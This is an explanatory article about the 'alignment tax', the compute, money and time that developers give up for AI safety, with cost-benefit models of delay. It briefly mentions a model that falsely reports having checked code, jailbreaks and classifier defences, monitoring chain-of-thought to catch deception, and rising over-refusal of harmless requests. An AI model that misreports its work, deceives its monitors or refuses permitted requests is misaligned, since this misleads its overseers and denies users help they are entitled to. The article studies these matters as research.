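# How much progress to give up for AI safety, and who should bear the cost of delay

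## What is traded against what

Artificial intelligence companies can make their systems safer, but most ways of doing so use resources that could have gone into making the systems more capable or selling them sooner. Economists, philosophers and the companies themselves disagree about how much to give up for safety and who should bear the loss. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make whole societies richer, but some of the people building it also think it could escape human control or kill everyone.

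### One pool of chips

The dispute mostly concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable models. Their main input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power some 1.5 million American homes. Its computing power rose even faster over the same two years, roughly seventeenfold, because newer chips do more with each watt.

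In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) sorts a developer's uses of compute into three categories. The first is inference, the chip time used to serve customers, such as when a chatbot answers a question. The second is capability research, which means training stronger models and running experiments to learn how to build them. The third is safety research, which aims to keep models from doing damage. It includes alignment (trying to give a model the aims its developers intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

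Capability research is mostly trial and error. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only a tenth of that went into the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 23 and 12 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. So a developer that gives up some compute for safety can usually run fewer experiments rather than cancel a model, and its next model will come later or be weaker.

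All three uses draw on the same chips. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.95 billion, of which at most 27 per cent went on serving customers. Customers wanted more than it could supply. A developer cannot quickly buy enough chips to end such a shortage, since Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for chips at short notice. The supply is therefore close to fixed within any given month, and a chip being used to test a model for dangerous behaviour cannot also serve paying customers or help to build the next model.

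It is hard to find out how much of the pool goes to safety, because the published breakdowns for OpenAI and Anthropic combine safety research with all other research. In Gan's model, a developer gives 5 per cent of its compute to safety research, 50 per cent to capability research and 45 per cent to customers, but these shares are assumptions for a scenario rather than measurements.

### Money, compute and time

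Safety can require a developer to spend money on staff, outside testers and protection against theft, to use chips for safety work instead of capability work, and to build or release a model later than it otherwise could. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for all the extra money, compute and time that a safe system takes compared with an equally useful unsafe one.

A single safety measure can delay a release, take chips away from capability research, and cost money. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, half of them used for capability research, and a new model ready for release. Its testers discover that the model sometimes reports having checked code when it hasn't. The managers hold the model back for eight weeks, move 10,000 chips from capability research to the safety team so that it can find the cause and retrain the model, and pay an outside laboratory $5 million to check the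 result.

The company gives up $5 million, plus whatever customers would have paid for the new model during those eight weeks. It also gives up the use of 10,000 chips for 56 days, or about 13 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour (Denain and Wu assume between $1.50 and $3), that is worth about $27 million, but the company owes the rent on its chips whatever it does with them, so the added loss is the research they would have done. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the chips make research twice as fast. Cutting research from 50,000 chips to 40,000 would then slow it by about 11 per cent. Over eight weeks, that would delay the next model by about six days, in addition to the eight-week delay for the finished model.

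The managers could have shifted the burden from one cost to another. Twice as many chips might have halved the wait, and renting extra chips at a premium would have spared the research programme. (There are limits to this. If the outside laboratory wants to watch the model at work for a month, no number of chips will shorten the month.)

Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds that the company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Anthropic must also keep paying many of its bills during a pause. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), it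 owes large minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft almost regardless of how much of their capacity it uses.

Holding back research can bring in money for a while, because a developer with more demand than chips can use the chips freed from research to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. Each additional dollar spent on serving would presumably bring in less than that average, and customers would eventually notice that the model had stopped improving.

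### Pausing, pacing and holding back a release

Restraint is any deliberate choice to develop or release AI more slowly than one could. People who argue about restraint often mean different kinds of it.

A pause stops all capability gains for a time. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a pause that also covers models a company uses only internally, enforced by making companies spend all their compute on inference. Gan also studies a version in which the freed research compute goes to safety research. The choice matters because under the inference-only version customers gain, but nobody learns how to make the next model safer.

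Pacing slows capability gains without stopping them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses the word to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so, while training continues. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, objects that the term is vague enough to cover many different policies. Its own version would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and, once a company crossed one, steer compute and staff towards customers, new applications or safety work. IFP adds that AI paced this way might still improve much faster than it does today. Pacing is measured against the speed developers could reach, which keeps rising as AI takes over more of the research.

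Deployment delay is the time between a model being ready and its general release. It does not have to slow capability research. In the invented example, the company could have used its unreleased model to help build the next one throughout the eight weeks that customers were waiting.

### The danger that restraint should reduce

Authors usually measure the benefit of restraint as a fall in the probability of catastrophe, the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, but they define catastrophe differently. Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, means the immediate death of everyone. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the conference slides *Existential Risk and Growth*, include anything that kills everyone or permanently reduces the world's welfare to about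 zero. If people lived comfortably under machines they could no longer overrule, only Gan would count that as a catastrophe, so a 10 per cent risk in one model may not be comparable to a 10 per cent risk in another.

Many of the calculations, Gan's among them, use a hazard rate: the chance that catastrophe strikes in a particular month if the world has escaped it until then. To turn monthly hazards into a probability, one first sums them; a total hazard of H then gives a probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which makes the probability of catastrophe within the year about 11 per cent. (It is a little less than 12 because the catastrophe can happen only once.)

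Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the field its terms for two kinds of hazard. A state hazard builds up with each month spent at a given level of technology, while a step hazard comes with each advance to a higher level, however long the advance takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state hazard. A large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it can happen. The standard example of a step hazard is moving to a new and untried technology.

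The case for delay depends partly on whether AI is a state hazard, a step hazard or both. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as one large step. On that view, waiting does not in itself make the step more dangerous, but it exposes humanity to other risks for longer. Gan argues that AI poses both kinds of hazard. A model already in use can act against its developers' intentions at any time, which is a state hazard, while training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown is a step hazard. Slowing down then spreads the same steps over a longer period, which adds state hazard from AI itself. A pause postpones the next step, but models already in use remain dangerous.

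In an invented example, today's models carry a state hazard of 0.5 per cent a month, and reaching the next level adds a step hazard of 10 per cent. If the advance takes one year, the total hazard is 0.06 plus 0.10, and the probability of catastrophe is about 15 per cent. If it takes two years and nothing else changes, the total rises to 0.22 and the probability to about 20 per cent, so going slower increases the risk. But if safety research halved both hazards throughout those two years, the probability would be about 10 per cent, lower than if the advance had taken one year without that research.

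The case for delay depends heavily on what people do with the time. Gan uses "productivity" to mean the amount of protection that safety research provides, and notes that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. Amodei thinks this productivity was very low in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried researchers, and is far higher now that there are capable models to study. That may well be right, but it doesn't provide a number for the calculation.

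### Delay has victims too

Bostrom reminds advocates of a halt that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or roughly 5 million a month and 62 million a year. If advanced AI would have led to treatments that saved some of them, then postponing it causes those people's deaths as surely as an accident with AI would. Amodei makes the point from experience, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

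The number of people who die each day is an upper limit on the lives lost to a day's delay. The actual loss depends on how many of those deaths AI could prevent, how long discoveries take to reach patients, and whether the AI arrives safely. If a year's delay held back treatments that would have saved a tenth of the people who die that year, it would lead to about 6 million deaths.

A month's delay to AI could cause at most five million deaths, about 0.06 per cent of the world's eight billion people. Counting only deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least 0.06 percentage points. But this count ignores how many years each person stands to lose or gain. Bostrom expects successful AI to lengthen lives enormously, so when he counts years of life instead of deaths, the case for haste becomes much stronger.

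Background risk in these models is the yearly chance of death, or of a disaster that ends civilisation, from causes other than advanced AI. It includes deaths from ordinary causes as well as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Because of this risk, standing still is not safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that where dangerous technology already exists, further progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who can wait for a better surgeon but remains at risk from the disease in the meantime. How well the comparison fits depends on how high the background risk is, and people who are young, healthy or mainly concerned with later generations may not see themselves as the patient.

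### Three questions

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him within days (Business Standard, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Berkowitz summed up their new position as safety ahead of growth, even at a cost (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026), but that leaves open what the cost should be.

How much is worth giving up for safety depends on the size of the danger, how much of that danger a dollar, a chip or a month of safety work removes, and what else the same resources could do.

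A company may say that it cannot slow down because a rival would overtake it, and a government may say the same of another country. Sometimes they are describing a real limit on what they could achieve, and sometimes a loss they would rather not accept.

Developers and their investors profit from fast AI progress and decide most of its pace. Third parties bear the harm or risk of a decision about pace without making it or profiting from it. They include a patient who dies waiting for a drug because of a delay, and a farmer who owns no AI shares and has never used a chatbot but is exposed to the risk of going fast. A policy that protects one of them may harm the other.

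## How large the cost of safer AI is

The alignment tax could in principle be anything from nothing to everything. If it were zero, a developer would lose nothing by making a system safe and would have no reason to release an unsafe one. At the other extreme, which the LessWrong forum's reference entry *Alignment Tax* labels "Max Tax", making a system safe would destroy all its usefulness, and the only choice would be between a dangerous system and none. (Some researchers say "safety tax" instead. Under either name, no government collects it.)

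Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, describes two ways to deal with a tax that lies somewhere in between. Companies and governments can pay it by accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is safe. Or researchers can reduce it by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding more efficient ways to align the rest. A smaller tax takes less willpower and coordination to pay.

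### Performance, development and waiting

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, described three taxes that come with aligning a model. A performance tax is a loss in what the model can do. A development tax is the researchers' time, the compute and the payments to human raters that go into aligning it. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to make a raw model aligned enough to release.

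Researchers usually measure the performance tax as a drop in a test score, which is hard to weigh against money. Leike proposed converting it into compute. If an aligned model needs T per cent more compute per task to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T per cent. One way to use more compute is to have the model write several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model must write two answers per task to match the score the unaligned model gets with one, the tax is 100 per cent.

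Leike's second example gives a tax of 40 per cent, but it should be 30. The model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one answer on the rest, so it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original compute. Leike counts all four answers as extra, even though the unaligned model would have written one of them anyway.

The measure works only where extra attempts help. If safety training has removed a skill, or if the system can't pick the best of its four answers, no amount of compute will restore the old score.

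Leike's figures for the other two kinds of tax are dated, but they give a sense of scale. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and Leike guessed that developing it cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the base model it was built on. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. The whole process took about nine months the first time and about three months once OpenAI could reuse its code and data.

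InstructGPT is also the classic case of a negative tax, because the training made the model more useful. People who compared answers preferred those from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, to those from the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, because a raw model isn't trained to help its user. Leike cautioned that the comparison left out content restrictions, which can make a model worse for people with legitimate requests. Training a model to refuse requests often brings no such gain in usefulness.

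### Reasoning lost in safety training

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. After this training, the model gave harmful answers to 0.8 per cent of a set of harmful prompts, down from 60.4 per cent, but its average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent. That was lower than the 40.8 per cent the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason.

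Every refusal in that training set began with the same short chain of thought. A second set, SafeChain, used long chains of thought and damaged reasoning less, with the model scoring 56.3 per cent, but it left the rate of harmful answers at 30.8 per cent. Either kind of training took less than 15 minutes on eight chips, which would cost about $4 at $2 per chip-hour, so nearly all of the safety tax was lost performance. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable for models built in this order.

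One of their own results is weak evidence against this. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model. When they trained a model that had already learned from a DeepSeek model on SafeChain, it lost only one point on the science test, though it also became only slightly safer. Perhaps the damage comes from making a model imitate writing unlike its own.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the same model. Training on the short refusals cut its average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent. They then had the original model put the refusals into its own words and trained a fresh copy on the result. That copy scored 48.7 per cent and still gave safe answers 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for the copy trained on the original refusals.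 Most of the loss had therefore come from the choice of training text. But with another set of safety examples, rewriting recovered only 3 of the 17 points lost.

A second cause is that ordinary training gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an example equal weight, so it also disturbs behaviour that has little to do with refusing. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the signal separating a safe answer from a harmful one is strongest in the first ten or so tokens, such as "Sure" or "Here". In their method, the model writes its own answer while a frozen copy, with safety instructions in its prompt, supplies a correction at each token, so almost nothing changes where the two already agree. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed examples, especially in the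 smallest models.

By November 2026, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had brought the loss of reasoning close to zero. At each training step, the method calculates one adjustment, s, that would make the model safer and another, r, that would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning s·r is negative, it replaces s with s − (s·r / r·r) r, which removes the part of s that would worsen reasoning. The average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 73.35 to 73.84 in a 14-billion-parameter model and fell from 65.50 to 64.82 in a 7-billion-parameter model. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so a single right answer moves the average by 0.67 points, and neither change is much bigger than that.

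But the model also refused more harmless requests. On questions that only look dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 4.7 to 22.3 per cent, and they reached 47.7 per cent when Sun and colleagues left out extra training on harmless questions. Sun and colleagues define the tax as a loss of reasoning ability, so by their definition it has almost disappeared. But someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program and gets a refusal still goes without help, and a reasoning score alone doesn't measure that loss. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

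These experiments used open models, most of them small, and "safety" in them mainly means refusing harmful requests. They do not measure what it would take to make sure that a much more capable model has no harmful aims of its own. Most of the arguments for restraint are based on the danger that such a model could have harmful aims.

### Filters around the model

A developer can also screen a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are separate AI models that check for jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving dangerous help. In automated tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It added 23.7 per cent to compute costs and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*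 (2026), the technical paper on the second version, the added compute and refusals limited the first version's use in practice. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second version adds only about 1 per cent to compute costs.

The extra compute fell more than twentyfold between the two versions, mostly because the second checks exchanges in two stages. A probe that uses little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a full classifier. The probe flags about 5.5 per cent of all exchanges, according to the United Nations University's article *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. If a full check uses about as much compute as the whole first system did, running it on 5.5 per cent of exchanges adds 0.055 × 23.7, or about 1.3 per cent, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Refusals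 also fell, to 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Protection improved too, and in more than 1,700 hours of trying, no attacker got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. If one action in a thousand could lead to catastrophe, a developer might use a hundred times the usual compute on each of those actions, perhaps by giving them to a specially vetted model. Total compute would then be 0.999 + 0.001 × 100, or about 1.1 times the original, which is a safety tax of about 10 per cent.

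Gooen considers that small. Leike thought even 10 per cent might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. The scheme also depends on recognising the dangerous actions in advance. Gooen suggests designing the work so that only a few agents handle them, much as companies let only a few employees move money out of the bank account.

### Keeping reasoning readable

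A chain of thought can help overseers spot cheating or deception, but only if they can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) splits readability into legibility, or whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, or whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models of 2025 did well on both.

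Keeping a model's reasoning readable can take more compute. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared a family of models trained for the study, the largest with about a hundred times the initial training compute of the smallest. It varied how long each model reasoned and tested how well a second model could detect things such as misbehaviour from the written reasoning. A small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down.

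A developer can therefore improve readability by running a smaller model for longer. This uses more compute per answer, and the larger model would have been slightly more capable with the same compute. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax. Its researchers trained each size of model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the small loss they found may not hold for other work. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports only a weak and inconsistent link between readability and ability in small open models, and one model that had become highly readable performed much worse.

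The larger cost may come later. Emmons and colleagues warn that new training methods or designs could make chains of thought unreadable. A developer who wanted to keep them readable would have to forgo those methods and designs, and rivals who used them would gain whatever advantage they offered.

### Which part of the tax shrinks

Some of these losses may fade as models grow, and Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of which ones. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space, so that moving the point one way makes the model safer and moving it another way makes it better at, say, algebra. Safety training moves the points, and developers keep the movement within a limit, B, to avoid wrecking the model.

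If the safety direction is at a right angle to a skill, training can go the full distance B along it without affecting the skill. At any other angle α, training that distance along the safety direction also changes the skill by B cos α. Young defines the tax rate τ for a single skill as cos² α. A developer who keeps the skill unchanged can still gain B√(1 − τ) in safety.

When the angle is 120 degrees, τ is 0.25. A full push increases safety by B and reduces skill by 0.5B. Steering around the skill increases safety by about 0.87B and leaves skill unchanged, so the developer gives up 13 per cent of the safety gain to keep the whole skill. Sun and colleagues similarly remove the harmful part of each adjustment, though they work on the model's parameters.

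At 60 degrees τ is also 0.25, because squaring the cosine removes its sign, but there the full push improves the skill by 0.5B. Young describes a tax rate near 1 as the hard case, in which gains in safety reduce skill almost one for one. By Young's own equations, that is true only when the two directions are opposed. When they coincide, safety and skill rise together and the tax is negative.

Young then splits the tax rate into two parts. The first arises because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so even unrelated concepts overlap a little. If the overlap is random, it adds m/d to the tax rate on average, where m is the number of unrelated skills and d is the number of dimensions. For 40 skills in 4,000 dimensions that is 0.01, and doubling the dimensions halves it, unless the number of skills grows as fast, in which case it doesn't shrink. The second part comes from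 the tasks themselves and remains however large the model becomes. For example, persuading readers and manipulating them both require understanding what they believe and how they will object, and much of the chemistry used to make a medicine is also used to make a poison.

Researchers could test the theory by measuring the tax on each task in models of increasing size, to see whether it keeps falling or levels off. The experiments on s1.1 allow a crude version of this test, because both teams trained it on the same short refusals. On a mathematics test that both used, the version with 7 billion parameters lost 71 points and the one with 32 billion lost 43. This is consistent with a tax that shrinks as models grow, but two models tested in different laboratories are weak evidence. Young considers only average behaviour, and expects the tax to be higher for a model that must stay safe under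 deliberate attack.

### Solved once or paid for ever

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the tax vary with the capability of a technology as a whole. At each level of capability, some amount of safety work would avert the danger. If we measure safety work and capability work in dollars or researcher-months, the tax is the ratio of total safety work to total capability work.

Some problems need solving only once. Fire-resistant materials protect buildings far larger than the ones their inventors had in mind. Others, such as computer security, need continual work because each advance in computing opens new ways to attack. If making AI safe took a single discovery costing $1 billion, that cost would equal 10 per cent of capability spending when the world had spent $10 billion on capability, and 0.1 per cent when it had spent $1 trillion. If safety instead always cost 10 per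 cent of capability spending, the total would by then have reached $100 billion and would still be growing. Many problems are a mixture of the two types. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals but still take up a little of every transmission.

One-time and ongoing safety costs call for different policies. If a problem has a lasting solution, governments could pay for the research, give the result to every developer, and limit AI capabilities only until the solution was ready. Competition would do little harm after that, because applying the solution would cost almost nothing. An ongoing cost requires permanent enforcement, because each developer gains by avoiding it every year, and a single pause would only postpone it.

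Leike similarly distinguished recurring from one-time costs for alignment research that AI systems carry out themselves. If the research for each new generation of AI would cost 1 per cent of that generation's development budget, but doing it with safe systems takes eleven times as much compute (a tax of 1,000 per cent), the research costs 11 per cent of the budget every generation. If one solution would serve all later generations, the percentage hardly matters compared with whether humanity can raise the total sum in time.

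The measured costs suggest that AI has both safety problems that stay solved and ones that need continuing work. Developers who have learned to write refusals in a model's own words can do the same for the next model with little extra effort. Preventing jailbreaks looks more like computer security. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that attackers usually find ways around defences that used to work. Leike also warned that existing training methods will fail once models take on tasks that people struggle to judge, so a solution that looks permanent may last only a few generations of models.

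Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise to a peak and then fall. A weak technology needs little safety work and a mature one needs only the routine use of known methods, but in between, researchers still have to develop those methods. For AI, Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak would come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A high peak is harder to coordinate around than a low one, especially if it comes suddenly or lasts a long time. A rule that fixed safety spending at 10 per cent would be wasteful for years and then, if the peak were 200 per cent, fall far short when the danger was greatest. After a sudden jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while.

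The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept, so each level of risk has its own curve. A little more spending makes a well-understood technology much safer, so its curves lie close together. The curves for AI may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent could cost many times what it took to reach 10 per cent.

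## How much money is worth spending

Governments already put a price on small risks of death, because they must decide which safety rules are worth their cost. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a society is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million and, on average, prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists infer these figures from surveys and from people's choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

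In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applied this tool to AI, valuing each life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 per person a year, or between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP. The estimate includes only people alive today. It is also an upper limit, because it assumes the spending removes the whole risk. The $10 million value is based on how people respond to risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the risk here is a hundred times larger.

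Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent and gave up about 4 per cent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. At $10 million a life, removing a 0.3 per cent risk is worth $30,000 a person, about nine times what Americans gave up. The comparison is loose, as Jones admits, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount. The 0.3 per cent is also the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it leaves out those whom the precautions saved.

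### Jones's model

In the formal model, a planner acting for the average American divides income between consumption and reducing AI risk. After T years, AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. The planner maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ)βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction people get from consumption now, δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the life they go on to have if they survive, and β discounts that life because it lies in the future. Spending on safety lowers c but also lowers δ. The planner should keep spending until the next dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the added chance of survival helps.

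Jones's baseline is a 1 per cent risk that arrives in ten years. At most half of that risk can be removed, and spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. After n years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ = 1% × (½ + ½ × (½)ⁿ)

so the first year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent and the second lowers it to 0.625 per cent. With these numbers, Jones calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

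| Assumption (baseline value) | Lower value | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Higher value | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Share of risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9 | 80% | 20.8 |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (50%) | 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Value of a statistical life ($10m) | $5m | 8.3 | $15m | 20.2 |
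| Years until the risk arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9 | 20 | 10.2 |

The amount worth spending depends most on the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove. More effective spending doesn't always raise that amount. If spending a year's GDP removes 80 per cent of the removable risk, the planner gets most of the benefit early and can stop sooner.

None of these cases includes future generations. When Jones also counts as many future people as are alive now, optimal spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

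Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. The average rose to 18.4 per cent when Jones counted the same number of future people, and to 20.7 per cent when Jones left out future people but allowed an initial risk of up to 10 per cent. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones was more cautious in slides presented in August 2025, describing $100 billion a year as straightforward to justify.

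In a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing. However valuable life is, money that hardly changes the risk is better spent on something else. Jones gives a quick test that multiplies three numbers: the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP; the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove; and the number of years. If the product is below 1, the planner should spend nothing. In the baseline, the numbers are about 0.6, 0.5 and 10, so the product is about 3. If safety spending were five times less effective, it would be about 0.6.

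### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The test contains a mistake that recurs throughout the model. If removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, and spending a year's GDP removes half of that risk, then the benefit is worth 0.3 of a year's GDP, which is less than the amount spent. Jones multiplies by ten because the spending lasts ten years, but the sacrifice also lasts ten years, and the equations count only one year of it.

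Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so the planner would be paying about four times the value of the added safety.

Once the equations include all ten years, the best spending is zero in the baseline and in every case in the table. Spending is still justified only in the case that counts future people, where the best amount falls from 29.5 to about 5 per cent of GDP. Most of the simulations with risks below 2 per cent would also give zero.

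In the corrected baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4 per cent. A 5 per cent risk justifies spending 8.3 per cent of GDP a year, and a 10 per cent risk justifies 15.8 per cent. Jones cites a survey in which more than 2,500 AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, although the questions were not about the next ten years. Anyone who accepts those estimates can therefore still defend very large budgets, but a 1 per cent risk doesn't justify them unless safety spending works better than Jones assumes.

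In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that the survey is strong evidence, because people handle small probabilities badly and the wording of a question can change their answers. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey was written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Climate change may be a better comparison than Covid, since its probabilities are more predictable and its disasters more concrete. Lashkari puts US spending on climate change at only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent.

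Lashkari also raises the question of how sensitive risk is to spending. In a rough calculation, Jones assumes that spending 1 per cent more lowers the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its value, which supports spending about $1,000 a person. The baseline assumes a reduction of 0.275 per cent, which supports spending about $13,800 a person. Jones has no data with which to choose between these assumptions.

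Lashkari also suggests two changes to how the planner decides. A planner who doesn't know the probabilities might choose the budget that does best under the worst plausible ones, which would often mean spending more. And since people will learn about the danger as they adopt AI, a good plan would adjust spending to the evidence instead of fixing one budget for a decade.

### A list of projects instead of a curve

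Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also use the value of a statistical life, but they start with particular things a government could buy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

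Their list includes vaccines, protective equipment, arms control, AI safety research and a network that monitors wastewater for new diseases. They expect these projects to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which amounts to at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing one.

That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley's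 best guess is that the projects would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and with less cautious values for life and discounting, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost.

The argument depends mostly on the guess that the list would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures, the list isn't worth its cost if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 points. The AI projects have far more room for error. Shulman and Thornley estimate that AI safety and governance would cost no more than $10 billion over the decade, and at that cost the work would only need to lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

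### Why not argue from future generations?

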